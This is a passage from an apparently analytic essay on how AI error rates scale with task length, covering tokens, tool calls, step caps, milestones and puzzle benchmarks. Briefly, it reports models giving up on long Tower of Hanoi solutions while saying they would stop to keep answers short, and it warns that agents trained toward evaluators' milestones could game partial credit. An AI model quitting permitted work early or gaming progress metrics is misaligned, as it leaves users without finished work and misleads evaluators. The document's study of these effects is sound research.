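The conclusion depends heavily on how k grows. If k is always 9% of n and the two error rates are constant, success still declines exponentially with n. Suppose that a 1,000-token answer contains 90 key tokens, that e_key is 1%, and that the other tokens are never wrong. The answer is correct 40% of the time. The success rate for a 4,000-token answer could then be anywhere from 3% to 40%:

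| Growth of k | Key tokens in 4,000 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to n | 360 | 3% |
| With the square root of n | 180 | 16% |
| With the logarithm of n | 108 | 34% |
| No further growth | 90 | 40% |

Arbuzov and colleagues present slower growth as a hypothesis. Their main evidence that k is small is an earlier finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend substantially on distant context. They also cite experiments in which changing a well-chosen 5–10% of the tokens in a text reversed a model's decision. They acknowledge that no one has yet measured k and the two error rates together on a single benchmark.

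The 9% figure is the share of tokens that count as key tokens, not a share of errors. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) explains that a reference model predicts each token of an existing text twice, once from the full context and once from nearby text only. A token is key if the full context makes it much easier to predict and it is not still hard to predict with that context. The second condition excludes many of the tokens a model is most likely to get wrong. The share also depends on how large the improvement has to be. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) counted improvements of any size and found that doubling the context made more than 40% of tokens easier to predict in almost all settings.

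Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked directly for harmful tokens in 1,610 mathematics solutions from seven small models. At each token, they had the model finish the solution 64 times to estimate its chance of reaching the right answer. They defined a cliff token as one at which this chance fell by at least 18 to 24 percentage points, depending on the chance before that token. In one solution, a model factorising 1,092 wrote a second 7 instead of a 3, and most continuations from there failed.

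Only 358 of the solutions contained cliff tokens, 709 in total. For failed solutions by Llama-3.1-8B to school-level problems, restarting just after the first cliff token gave the right answer 23% of the time, compared with 60% when restarting just before it. This is good evidence that one token can cause much of the drop in a solution's chance of success, though the method misses gradual declines. Raising the threshold's base value from 10 to 20 percentage points leaves only 202 cliff tokens.

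The damage was often reversible, contrary to LeCun's assumption. Of the solutions with a cliff token, 32.4% still ended correctly. In one, the chance of success fell from 69% to 34% at one token and from 44% to 16% at another, then rose to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic. Cliff tokens also occurred where the model was nearly certain. Qwen3-8B had given 48% of its cliff tokens a probability of about 99% or more.

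Some failures cannot be traced to any particular token. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to study two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems. They treated a solution as recoverable at a given point if the model's estimated chance of success was above 10% there or at any later point. More than half of the failed solutions were unrecoverable before the model wrote anything. If (1 − e)^n is fitted to such failures, the resulting error rate per token reflects the difficulty of the problem.

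### Measurements of error against length

Raju and Netrapalli measured how accuracy changes with length, using 200,000 prompts and three reasoning models. The tasks included reversing a list, adding long numbers and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Length was set by the task, for example by the number of items in the list, and not by the number of tokens a model wrote. A constant error rate per output token fitted the results poorly. Accuracy stayed near 100% on short tasks, then fell steeply as tasks got longer.

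Their explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it chooses the next one. Small errors in attention build up over a text, but the model writes a wrong token only when the accumulated error crosses a threshold. They assume that the typical size of this error grows in proportion to the length c. The resulting formula has two parameters: a noise rate r, and a number q that represents how many kinds of mistake are plausible. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

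accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

The table compares this curve with an exponential, with both set to 50% at a length of 100.

| Length | Threshold model, q = 2 | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | over 99.9% | 84% |
| 50 | 94% | 71% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 16% | 25% |
| 400 | 4% | 6% |
| 800 | 1.1% | 0.4% |

If the threshold model is right, extrapolating from short tasks can greatly overestimate success on longer ones. Someone who measured 94% success at length 50 and assumed a constant error rate would predict 88% at length 100, when the true figure is 50%. The choice of unit still doesn't matter if the conversion is constant, because doubling every length only divides r by four.

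The formula fitted most of the results well, but it failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. It worked again when the prompt prescribed a method of addition, which suggests that Pro had used different methods for different lengths. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accuracy on repetitive tasks fell faster than an exponential, typically beyond a length of 10 to 300. The developers of MAKER, a system that solves puzzles one move at a time, saw errors jump in replies longer than about 700 tokens.

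A constant error rate per token is approximately right in some cases. *Rationally Linearized MLPs* (2026) describes a model in which approximations replace some of the original layers. The replacement reduced the model's accuracy by 3% of its original value on a benchmark with solutions of about 1,500 tokens, and by 41% on one with solutions of about 16,000. These losses imply similar error rates of 0.002% and 0.003% per token. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty, but a roughly constant rate is plausible because the approximations add a small error at every token.

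*Lost in Stories* (2026) reports that the number of contradictions in long stories also grows roughly in proportion to length, as it would at a constant rate. A single contradiction doesn't ruin a story the way a wrong digit ruins a sum, however. The correlation between length and errors was 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp but only 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Length as a cause and as a symptom

The story experiment did not fix how much the models wrote. Longer answers in such data may contain more errors because every extra token is another chance to go wrong. But a model that is already confused may also write more as it backtracks and retries, just as failing agents often take more turns. Hard problems can also make answers both longer and less accurate.

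An experiment can separate these explanations by assigning the length at random. A researcher could place either 1,000 or 10,000 tokens of correct but unnecessary working before the same final calculation. If accuracy is lower after the longer text, length itself causes errors. If accuracy is the same, but longer answers are still wrong more often when their length isn't assigned, length is probably a symptom of confusion or difficulty.

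*A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) reports a partial version of this test, in which the maximum number of tokens GPT-5 could use to answer questions about short programs was varied. GPT-5 needed a minimum number of tokens to do well on programs in the standard form, but a higher limit did not let it do well on the same programs in an unfamiliar form. The smaller GPT-5 mini did not improve with higher limits. However, a maximum doesn't determine how many tokens a model uses, because the model can stop early. A low maximum may also cut off a solution that was going well.

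Sinha and colleagues came closer by replacing the model's earlier answers in the running-total task with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measuring its accuracy at the hundredth turn. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. This is also evidence against a constant error rate. When more of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy at the same length fell further. Earlier mistakes did not affect models that reasoned before answering.

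## Counting tool calls, turns and environment actions

An agent affects files and websites only when the scaffold reads its tokens and carries out the actions they specify. These actions are easier to interpret than tokens, since each one is a search, a click or a file change. But the number of actions depends on the scaffold and its tools as well as on the task.

### From model output to events

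An engineer can count turns (the model's replies), tool calls (made within those replies) or environment actions (the operations that the calls perform on files, websites and other systems). The three counts agree only if every reply contains one call and every call performs one operation.

Many scaffolds accept several calls in one reply. *ComponentBench*, a test of agents that operate web pages, includes a scaffold called Browser-Use, in which a "step" is a turn of up to four actions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a format in which one call can use the result of an earlier call in the same reply, so one turn can include even operations that depend on one another. A single call can also run a script that performs hundreds of operations in a loop.

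The number of steps also depends on whether the agent clicks through an interface or calls a tool. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of installing an extension in the code editor VS Code, which takes at least four mouse and keyboard actions but only one call to a suitable tool.

Retries and helper models add calls that may not appear in the count. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) describes GTA1, an agent that operates a desktop computer. For each action, GTA1 calls a model four times in parallel for proposals and repeats any call that produces no valid one, making up to twelve calls in total. Another call chooses among the proposals, and a smaller model works out where on the screen to click. One click can take between 6 and 14 model calls. The invalid proposals never reach the desktop, so an error rate per click doesn't count them.

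Sub-agents cause a similar problem. If an agent delegates a search to a second agent that makes 30 calls, the first agent's log shows one call, while the whole system has made 31.

### Renaming 50 files

Suppose a user asks an agent to rename 50 photographs according to a simple rule. In a graphical file manager, the agent takes four actions for each file, or 200 in total: it selects the file, presses the rename key, types the new name and presses Enter. With a tool that renames one file at a time, the agent lists the folder and then makes 50 rename calls. If it can run scripts, it lists the folder and runs one short program.

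Suppose also that the agent completes the task 90% of the time whichever interface it uses. The table counts a final message to the user as a turn.

| Interface | Turns | Actions or tool calls | Files renamed | Implied error rate per action or call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File manager, one action per turn | 201 | 200 | 50 | 0.05% |
| Renaming tool, one call per turn | 52 | 51 | 50 | 0.2% |
| Renaming tool, all 50 renaming calls in one turn | 3 | 51 | 50 | 0.2% |
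| Script | 3 | 2 | 50 | 5.1% |

The implied error rate is about a hundred times as high for the script as for the file manager, although the agent is equally reliable with both. These rates lead to different predictions for a larger folder. For 500 files, the file manager needs 2,000 actions, so the predicted success rate falls to 35%. The script still needs two calls, so its predicted success rate stays at 90%.

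Either prediction could be right, depending on the cause of the errors. A typing mistake affects one file, and a larger folder gives more chances to make one. A misunderstanding of the renaming rule affects every file at once and is no more likely with 500 files than with 50. In a script, that misunderstanding produces 50 wrong names from one wrong call.

Required length still depends on which actions the interface makes available. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the smallest number of effective actions that an optimal agent would need, and gives a value of 8 for finding and buying headphones online for under $200. For the photographs in the examples above, the smallest number is 200, 51 or 2, depending on the interface. Action counts are also hard to compare across settings. The paper reports that robot agents can break down after only a few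 actions, while web agents can remain reliable at similar counts.

### Measured differences between interfaces

OSWorld is a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop applications. For each task, Abhyankar and colleagues wrote out a solution that a person could follow and counted its length in two ways. The first count treats every click or key press as a step. The second treats a group of actions, such as clicking on a cell, typing a formula and filling the column, as one step if a person could do them all from the same view of the screen.

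| Application | Single actions | Groups | Actions per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (web browser) | 5.8 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 7.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 13.2 | 4.5 | 2.9 |

Spreadsheet tasks are more than twice as long as browser tasks when measured in single actions, but almost the same length when measured in groups of actions. If an agent completes half the tasks in each application, and every task has the average length for its application, its error rate per action is 11% in the browser and 5% in the spreadsheet, so it seems much better at spreadsheets. Its error rate per group is 15% in the browser and 14% in the spreadsheet. The number of actions per group again varies, even though both counts use the same human solutions.

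Jia and colleagues ran agents on 361 OSWorld tasks with two interfaces. One allowed only mouse and keyboard actions, and the other also let agents call tools from a set of 158. An earlier experiment in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used 82 tasks that typically required several tools. Models either requested one tool at a time in the JSON data format or wrote Python code that could combine tools and repeat calls in a loop. The table shows some results from both experiments, with the error rate that the per-step error model implies.

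| Model and tasks | Interface | Average steps | Success rate | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, tool tasks | JSON | 7.6 | 52.4% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4, tool tasks | Python code | 5.5 | 74.4% | 5.2% |
| o3, desktop tasks | Mouse and keyboard | 44.8 | 12.8% | 4.5% |
| o3, desktop tasks | With tools added | 32.1 | 25.2% | 4.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, desktop tasks | Mouse and keyboard | 24.7 | 40.1% | 3.6% |
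| Claude 4 Sonnet, desktop tasks | With tools added | 20.1 | 43.3% | 4.1% |

All three models succeeded more often and took fewer steps with the richer interface, but the implied error rate fell for GPT-4, barely changed for o3 and rose for Claude. Claude took fewer steps and some of them did more work, so its higher rate doesn't mean that tools made it less reliable. The average step counts also include failed runs, so these rates are estimates from fitting the model to published averages, not true error rates.

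A richer interface doesn't always help. Qwen2.5-VL, a model from Alibaba, took 37.2 steps on the desktop tasks with tools and 30.5 without them, and its success rate rose by less than one percentage point with tools. In the experiment with Python code, 12 of 17 models did best with code, but the small model Claude Instant succeeded on 20.7% of tasks with code and 31.7% with JSON.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) shows that part of the error rate in tool calling comes from the format. It compares JSON calls with programmatic tool calling, in which a model writes a program that calls the tools. Of the 14 models tested on 309 tasks, 11 did at least as well with programs as with JSON. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 72.2% with JSON to 82.8% with programs. The older GPT-4.1 fell from 81.9% to 62.1%, mainly because it wrote the escape code for a line break where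 the program needed an actual line break. This one formatting error stopped any program longer than one line from running, so all the calls in it failed.

Patel and colleagues also tested chains of 2 to 20 calls in which each call needs the result of the one before. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 80.8% of the chains with JSON, where each call takes a separate turn, and 96.2% with a single program. If the program counts as one step, its error rate is 3.8%. If a typical chain had ten calls, the JSON result would imply an error rate of 2.1% per call, so the less successful interface would have the lower error rate per step. The two conditions also involved different work, because the model had to calculate the intermediate results itself when it wrote a program.

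Claude Sonnet 5 could request dozens of independent calls as JSON in one turn without error, but it began to leave some out at around 70. Using a program, it produced all 100 calls in the largest test. If the error rate per call were constant, the JSON results would decline gradually, with some omissions well before 70.

Training can change which interface suits a model. In *ProgAgent*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-14B either to call tools directly or to call them from programs. They tested each version with both interfaces on LOCA-bench, where agents have to work with large amounts of data.

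| Version | Direct calls | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on direct calls | 9.0% | 20.7% |
| Trained on programs | 13.9% | 38.3% |

On a second benchmark, MCP-Atlas, the untrained model did better with direct calls (12.4%) than with programs (3.8%), while the version trained on programs did slightly better with programs (45.6%) than with direct calls (41.6%). A model's error rate on a task therefore depends on both the model and its interface.

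During training, the agents that wrote programs made about half as many tool calls as those that called tools directly. On LOCA-bench, the success rate was 9.0% with direct calls and 38.3% with programs, so programs reduced the total hazard of a task by about 60%, from 2.41 to 0.96. If programs also halved the number of calls there, that would account for most of the reduction, and the hazard per call would be only about 20% lower. An engineer who looked only at errors per call would then miss most of the improvement. Counting programs instead of calls is also a problem, because programs vary in size. On browser tasks, 41% of the trained agent's programs contained a single tool call and no other logic.

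The interface can affect the error rate per step even when each step is a single action. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin et al., 2026) tested agents on 2,910 short tasks with common parts of web pages, such as date pickers and sliders. GPT-5 mini completed 83.1% of the tasks when it received a text description of the page's controls and could refer to them by number. It completed 48.9% when it had only a screenshot and had to give coordinates. People needed an average of 2.7 actions per task. If that average is taken as the required length, the implied error rate per action is 6.6% with the description and 23% with only the screenshot.

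Some actions are also much more likely to fail than others. Resizing a table column takes a person at most two actions, but the agents succeeded only 24% of the time on average. They succeeded 92% of the time on the family of tasks that involved commands and navigation. If both kinds of action counted as equal steps, an agent's error rate would depend mainly on how often its tasks involve dragging.

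### Realized length as a result of failure

The number of steps in a log is a realized length, so it includes whatever the agent did after going wrong. Suppose 100 runs attempt the same task, which needs 20 operations. Seventy runs succeed in exactly 20. In the other 30, the agent goes wrong and repeats itself until it reaches 80. The average length is 38, and fitting p^n to a 70% success rate with n = 38 gives an error rate of 0.9% per operation. Using the required length, n = 20, gives 1.8%. A chart of success against realized length would be even more misleading, since it would show 100% success at 20 operations and 0% at 80, although every run attempted the same task.

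Agents often get stuck in loops. Guan and colleagues found that 56% of failed runs ended in a loop of repeated actions. Loops occurred at similar rates across every kind of underlying failure, so the researchers regard looping as a symptom. Abhyankar and colleagues examined GTA1's failed runs of more than 50 steps and attributed 66% of the steps to loops in which the agent kept clicking in the wrong place. In one run, the agent was asked to make Bing the default search engine and used all 100 allowed steps, 72 of them in ten loops.

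Studies usually find that failed runs are longer than successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed runs were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer for three programming agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) found that three web agents took nearly twice as many steps on failed tasks as on successful ones, mainly because they repeated actions or met unexpected pop-up windows.

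These comparisons mix the effects of failure and difficulty, because harder tasks take more steps even when the agent succeeds. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) separates the two. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when different agents attempted the same task, those that succeeded took about 10% more steps than those that failed. Some of the extra steps may have been useful checks. SWE-agent with GPT-4 solved only 23% of the tasks and spent only 13% of its steps on validation. Step count alone therefore can't distinguish between a hard task, a stuck agent and a careful one.

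The scaffold also affects realized length. SWE-agent usually takes two to three times as many steps as OpenHands, another programming scaffold. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) argues that researchers can trace such differences to particular design choices by reading the scaffolds' source code.

A benchmark's rules for ending a run can make failed runs shorter than successful ones, reversing the usual pattern. Fan, Ye and colleagues collected 1,000 runs from four benchmarks for *AgentProcessBench* (2026). On GAIA, a set of research questions, failed runs averaged 7.8 turns and successful ones 4.0. On BFCL, a test of tool use, failed runs averaged 9.6 turns and successful ones 11.5. The researchers attribute the reversal to a BFCL rule that ends a round as soon as the model replies without calling a tool.

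### Step caps

Most benchmarks stop an agent after a fixed number of steps and count the unfinished run as a failure. A cap limits costs, but it also changes both numbers in the formula. Jia and colleagues ran the same agents with caps of 15 and 50 steps. The table shows the results for o3 using only a mouse and keyboard.

| Cap | Average steps | Success rate | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|
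| 15 | 14.0 | 8.3% | 16% |
| 50 | 44.8 | 12.8% | 4.5% |

The implied error rate falls by almost three quarters, although the model, tasks and interface are the same. Success rose only slightly, but the average length more than tripled because most runs failed and many continued to the cap or close to it. For an agent that rarely succeeds, average length mostly reflects the cap. In the 2024 experiment with Python code, which capped runs at ten turns, one model failed every task when using JSON and averaged exactly 10.0 turns.

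A cap can also cut off runs that would have succeeded. In *ComponentBench*, GPT-5 mini working from screenshots completed 48.9% of tasks within 20 steps, 28.2% within twice the number of steps a person took, and 19.0% within the number a person took. A cap at the person's step count would have made the agent look much less reliable per step, even if it had taken the same actions up to that point.

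Caps on the number of actions distort the relationship between success and length most on long tasks. For example, an agent might never make a fatal mistake but take 1.5 actions for every one that a task requires. With a cap of 20 actions, it completes every task that requires up to 13 actions and none that requires more. Fitting an error rate to these results would wrongly attribute the sudden drop in success to fatal mistakes.

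The same step cap may allow different amounts of work. *ComponentBench* gave all agents 20 steps, but Browser-Use could perform up to 80 actions in those steps and the other interfaces only 20. The caps themselves differed on the OSWorld leaderboard that Abhyankar and colleagues analysed, which included agents limited to 15, 50 and 100 steps.

Statisticians call an observation censored if it stops before the event of interest happens. A run that reaches the cap without an error is censored, since it shows only that the agent made no error in that many steps. Treating it as an error makes the estimated hazard too high. Standard methods for censored data can correct for this, but they assume the runs cut off were no more likely to fail than those that continued. This assumption is usually doubtful, because agents often reach the cap when they are stuck. Leaving capped runs out would make the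 estimated hazard too low for the same reason.

### Marking a step as right or wrong

Knowing where each run first went wrong would avoid most of these problems. The per-step error rate would be the number of first errors divided by the number of steps attempted up to and including those errors, plus all the steps in successful runs. In the example of 100 runs, if the 30 failed runs first went wrong at the tenth operation on average, the denominator is 70 × 20 + 30 × 10 = 1,700 operations. The error rate is 30/1,700, or 1.8%, which matches the rate from the required length. The looping doesn't affect this rate because it comes after the first error.

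This method requires people or models to judge individual steps, and some steps are neither right nor wrong. An agent that opens a plausible web address and finds that the page no longer exists has made no mistake, but it is no closer to the answer. Fan and colleagues therefore labeled each of the 8,509 turns in their collection +1 if it was correct and advanced the task, 0 if it was neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. In successful GAIA runs, 12.4% of turns were wrong and 6.7% were neutral, so counting neutral turns as errors would raise the share of errors to 19.1%.

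The wrong turns in successful runs also show that a single error often doesn't make the task fail. On GAIA, there was about one wrong turn for every two successful runs.

After an error, annotators also marked every later turn that depended on it as wrong, until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated. This makes the labels more consistent, but it means the share of wrong turns isn't a per-step error rate. In failed GAIA runs, 62.6% of turns were marked wrong, and many may have followed from one mistake. The measure also makes agents that give up early look better. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model that Fan and colleagues studied, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct turns, because it often stopped before making more errors.

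Two experts labeled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of turns. They could see suggested labels from three AI models, which may have raised the agreement. When a separate group labeled 100 of the runs without these suggestions, its labels matched the originals on 84.1% of turns. This agreement is good for comparing agents that make many mistakes. But if two agents' true error rates are near 1% per turn, disagreement between labelers on more than 10% of turns could easily hide a large difference between the agents.

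AI judges have more trouble locating the first error than errors in general. Of the 20 models Fan and colleagues tested, the best matched the human labels on 81.6% of turns, but identified the same first error as the human labels, or correctly found none, in only 65.8% of runs.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues compared two ways of locating the mistake behind a failure. They used 88 failed runs from a public collection in which people had already labeled the decisive step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. For each run, they looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure. This fault came before the decisive step in 37 runs, at the same step in 40 and after it in 11. When the fault came earlier, a plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption that the decisive step acted on. In most of the 11 later cases, the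 agents had repaired the labeled error and then failed because of a different one.

Claude, an AI model, located the earliest faults, and Wang and colleagues report no check of its agreement with human annotators. Some of the differences may therefore be Claude's mistakes, but others would remain even with perfect annotation because the two definitions differ. *Failure as a Process*, which covers 1,794 annotated runs by programming agents, also found that the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later.

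The choice of definition can change the error rate considerably. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the earliest fault came at a median of 18% of the way through, or about step 6 of a 33-step run. Counting only the steps up to that fault gives one error in 6 steps. When the decisive step came after the earliest fault, it typically came three steps later, which would give one error in 9. Dividing by the full length of the run would give one in 33.

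Some failures don't belong to any of the agent's steps. The same collection contains 58 hand-crafted runs by Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter blocked a call and ended the run. In 25 of those, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators nevertheless attributed 21 of these 25 failures to one of the agents under the directing agent, usually the one that browsed the web.

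## Counting subgoals and the moves of a reference solution

The number of steps in a run's log depends on the agent and its scaffold as well as the task. A task's designer can remove the agent's and scaffold's influence by setting the number of steps, n, before any agent starts. To do this, the designer counts either the moves in the shortest correct solution or the subgoals (milestones) that a solution has to reach.

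The drawback is that someone has to choose how to divide the task, and an agent may take another valid route. Suppose the designer of a debugging task lists "open the error log" as a milestone, but an agent finds the bug by reading the source code. The agent completes the task but misses a milestone, so the count includes an error the agent didn't make. Puzzles largely avoid this problem because their rules determine the length of the shortest solution.

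### Tower of Hanoi and river crossing

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The player has to move all the other disks to the spare peg before moving the largest, then move them all again to put them back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so D disks need 2^D − 1 moves. Five disks need 31 moves, ten need 1,023, and twenty need just over a million, the length of MAKER's run in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025).

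In the river-crossing puzzle, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there. Three pairs with a boat for two people need 11 crossings.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models these puzzles and two others. The models had to write out a complete list of moves, usually within 64,000 tokens, and a program checked each move. A list was correct if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, even if a shorter solution existed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better on Hanoi than on river crossing:

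| Puzzle | Shortest solution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 31 moves | Near-perfect accuracy |
| Hanoi, 10 disks | 1,023 moves | Failure, often with the first error around move 100 |
| River crossing, 3 pairs | 11 moves | Failure, with the first error around move 4 |

The models that Shojaee and colleagues tested solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves. A 50% success rate at 100 moves implies an error rate of 0.7% per move. At that rate, the models would solve 93% of 11-move puzzles, but they consistently failed the 11-move river crossing. The researchers suggest that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples in training. They therefore mainly compare lengths within one puzzle, not between puzzles.

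Even within Hanoi, the risk of a mistake on a given move isn't fixed. Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. The shortest 12-disk solution begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the 10-disk puzzle, so a model following the shortest route can fail sooner on the same moves when the puzzle is longer.

Shojaee and colleagues also report that accuracy collapses as they add disks. Some of this suddenness comes from the formula 2^D − 1, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If the error rate per move were constant, adding a disk would roughly square the success rate. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of 8-disk puzzles, which implies an error rate of 0.67% per move. At that rate it would solve 43% of 7-disk puzzles and 3% of 9-disk puzzles. The model had 25 attempts at each size, and with a true success rate of 3%,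 all 25 would fail more than 40% of the time. The reported collapse at 9 disks is therefore compatible with a constant error rate.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) expect genuine reasoning to decline gradually as puzzles get harder, and take an abrupt collapse as a sign of pattern matching. But they also approximate the success rate on Hanoi as p^(2^D − 1), which falls abruptly as disks are added, whatever causes the errors.

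### Objections to the puzzle results

The first version of *The Illusion of Thinking* included river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, pointed out that models lost marks for not solving these impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues removed them, but noted that most models already failed with three pairs.

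*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which needs almost 200 crossings. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three.

The larger puzzle is easier because it has a simple routine. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and repeating this takes everyone over in 197 crossings without separating an actor from their agent. The routine needs four seats, so it doesn't work for five pairs in a boat for three. Their shortest solution takes only 11 crossings. Three pairs in a boat for two also need 11 crossings, and Gemini solved that puzzle with little difficulty. So two versions of the same puzzle can have equally short solutions but very different success rates.

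Another objection is that models may fail because the answers are too long. Lawsen estimates that each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a complete list for 13 disks would exceed the 64,000-token limit. Most models failed before 9 disks, well within the limit, but he argues that some stopped before they had to, and one wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move usually came long before the end of the solution.

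Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured how often models give up in this way. They gave six models Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks, all of which fitted within the models' token limits. A panel of language models then judged whether each failed answer expressed doubt about having enough tokens or capacity to finish. The panel found such doubt in 73.4% of failures by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66.3% by DeepSeek-R1, but in only 10.7% by the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that declines to write the list hasn't made a mistake on any particular move, so spreading such failures over 2^D − 1 moves produces an error rate for moves the model never attempted.

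Giving up is only part of the explanation. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had Gemini write only a few moves at a time and continue from the resulting position, so that no single answer was long. It still failed consistently at about 8 disks and above. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and they often made legal moves back and forth without reaching the goal, a failure that counting illegal moves would miss.

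Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Most of the programs were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. As with the script that renames 50 files, the length of the shortest solution depends on which actions the designer allows. Shojaee and colleagues object that a program doesn't test whether a model can carry out the moves itself. In their experiments, putting the algorithm in the prompt did not improve accuracy. Both results are consistent with models that know the method but make mistakes when they carry out the moves themselves.

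Some later models do better on Hanoi. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini solved 73% of a set of Hanoi puzzles on its own and 91% as part of a larger planning system. Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy still dropped sharply beyond a certain difficulty, often by more than 50%, and gains on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others. If one model does better than another on Hanoi but worse on river crossing, no choice of lengths for the two puzzles can give both models a constant error rate.

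### Milestones and partial credit

Most office and programming tasks have no provably shortest solution, so their designers list milestones instead. In TheAgentCompany, the simulated software company, Xu and colleagues wrote checkpoints for each task and gave each one points according to its importance. An agent gets half its score on a task from the share of points it earns, and the other half only if it completes the whole task.

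Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%, which implies that it earned about a quarter of the points on the tasks it failed. Pass-or-fail scoring would treat those runs the same as runs in which the agent achieved nothing.

Chen and colleagues observe that a single final result becomes less informative as tasks lengthen. Two agents that fail every run have the same success rate, even if one stops at the first milestone and the other reaches the second-to-last. Partial credit would distinguish them, but it depends on the designer's idea of progress. Chen and colleagues warn that developers may train agents on the same assumptions about progress that evaluators use to test them. An agent could then get better at reaching milestones without getting much better at finishing tasks, and the partial scores wouldn't reveal the problem.

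Points measure importance, which is different from length or risk. Suppose an agent attempts a programming task 1,000 times, and the task has three milestones:

| Milestone | Runs that reach it | Share of runs that reached the previous milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the bug | 950 | 95% |
| Repair the code | 475 | 50% |
| Install the new version | 451 | 95% |

The agent completes the task 45% of the time, and most of its failures happen at the repair. Neither the final result nor a fitted error rate shows this. With n = 3, the per-step error model gives a rate of 23% per milestone, but the actual rates are 5%, 50% and 5%. The milestones may be just as unequal in human time, since a programmer might reproduce the bug in five minutes and then spend an afternoon repairing it.

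### Splitting a milestone

Now suppose the designer divides the repair into finding the cause, which the agent manages 80% of the time, and correcting the code, which it then manages 62.5% of the time. The agent still completes the repair 50% of the time. It does the same work and completes the task just as often, but n has risen from 3 to 4. The designer could also have kept the repair as one milestone and divided each of the easy milestones into ten parts.

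| List of milestones | n | Success rate | Fitted error rate per milestone | Predicted success on a task with six milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 45% | 23% | 20% |
| Repair split in two | 4 | 45% | 18% | 30% |
| Easy milestones each split into ten | 21 | 45% | 3.7% | 80% |

The last column applies each fitted rate to a different task that another designer divided into six milestones. The prediction ranges from 20% to 80%, depending only on how finely the first designer divided the work. The changes would cancel out if both designers divided their tasks in the same proportion, but they have no obvious way to do so because a milestone has no natural size.

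The split also changes partial credit. A run that finds the cause but doesn't correct the code reaches one of three milestones on the original list and two of four after the split. If all milestones are worth equal points, its partial credit rises from 33% to 50%.

### Lengthening tasks by a known amount

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang and colleagues lengthened short tasks instead of dividing long ones. They ran agents based on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms.

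For operating systems and databases, they insert extra steps that even an optimal agent couldn't skip. Each extension typically adds one or two permission checks to an operating-system task, or two or three filtering operations to a database task. For websites and robots, they join separate tasks. In one joined web task, the agent has to find out what customers thought of a brush, how much the user's latest cancelled order cost and how much the latest pending order cost. The required length of a joined task is the sum of the lengths of its parts, plus any actions needed to switch between them or check that one part hasn't disturbed another.

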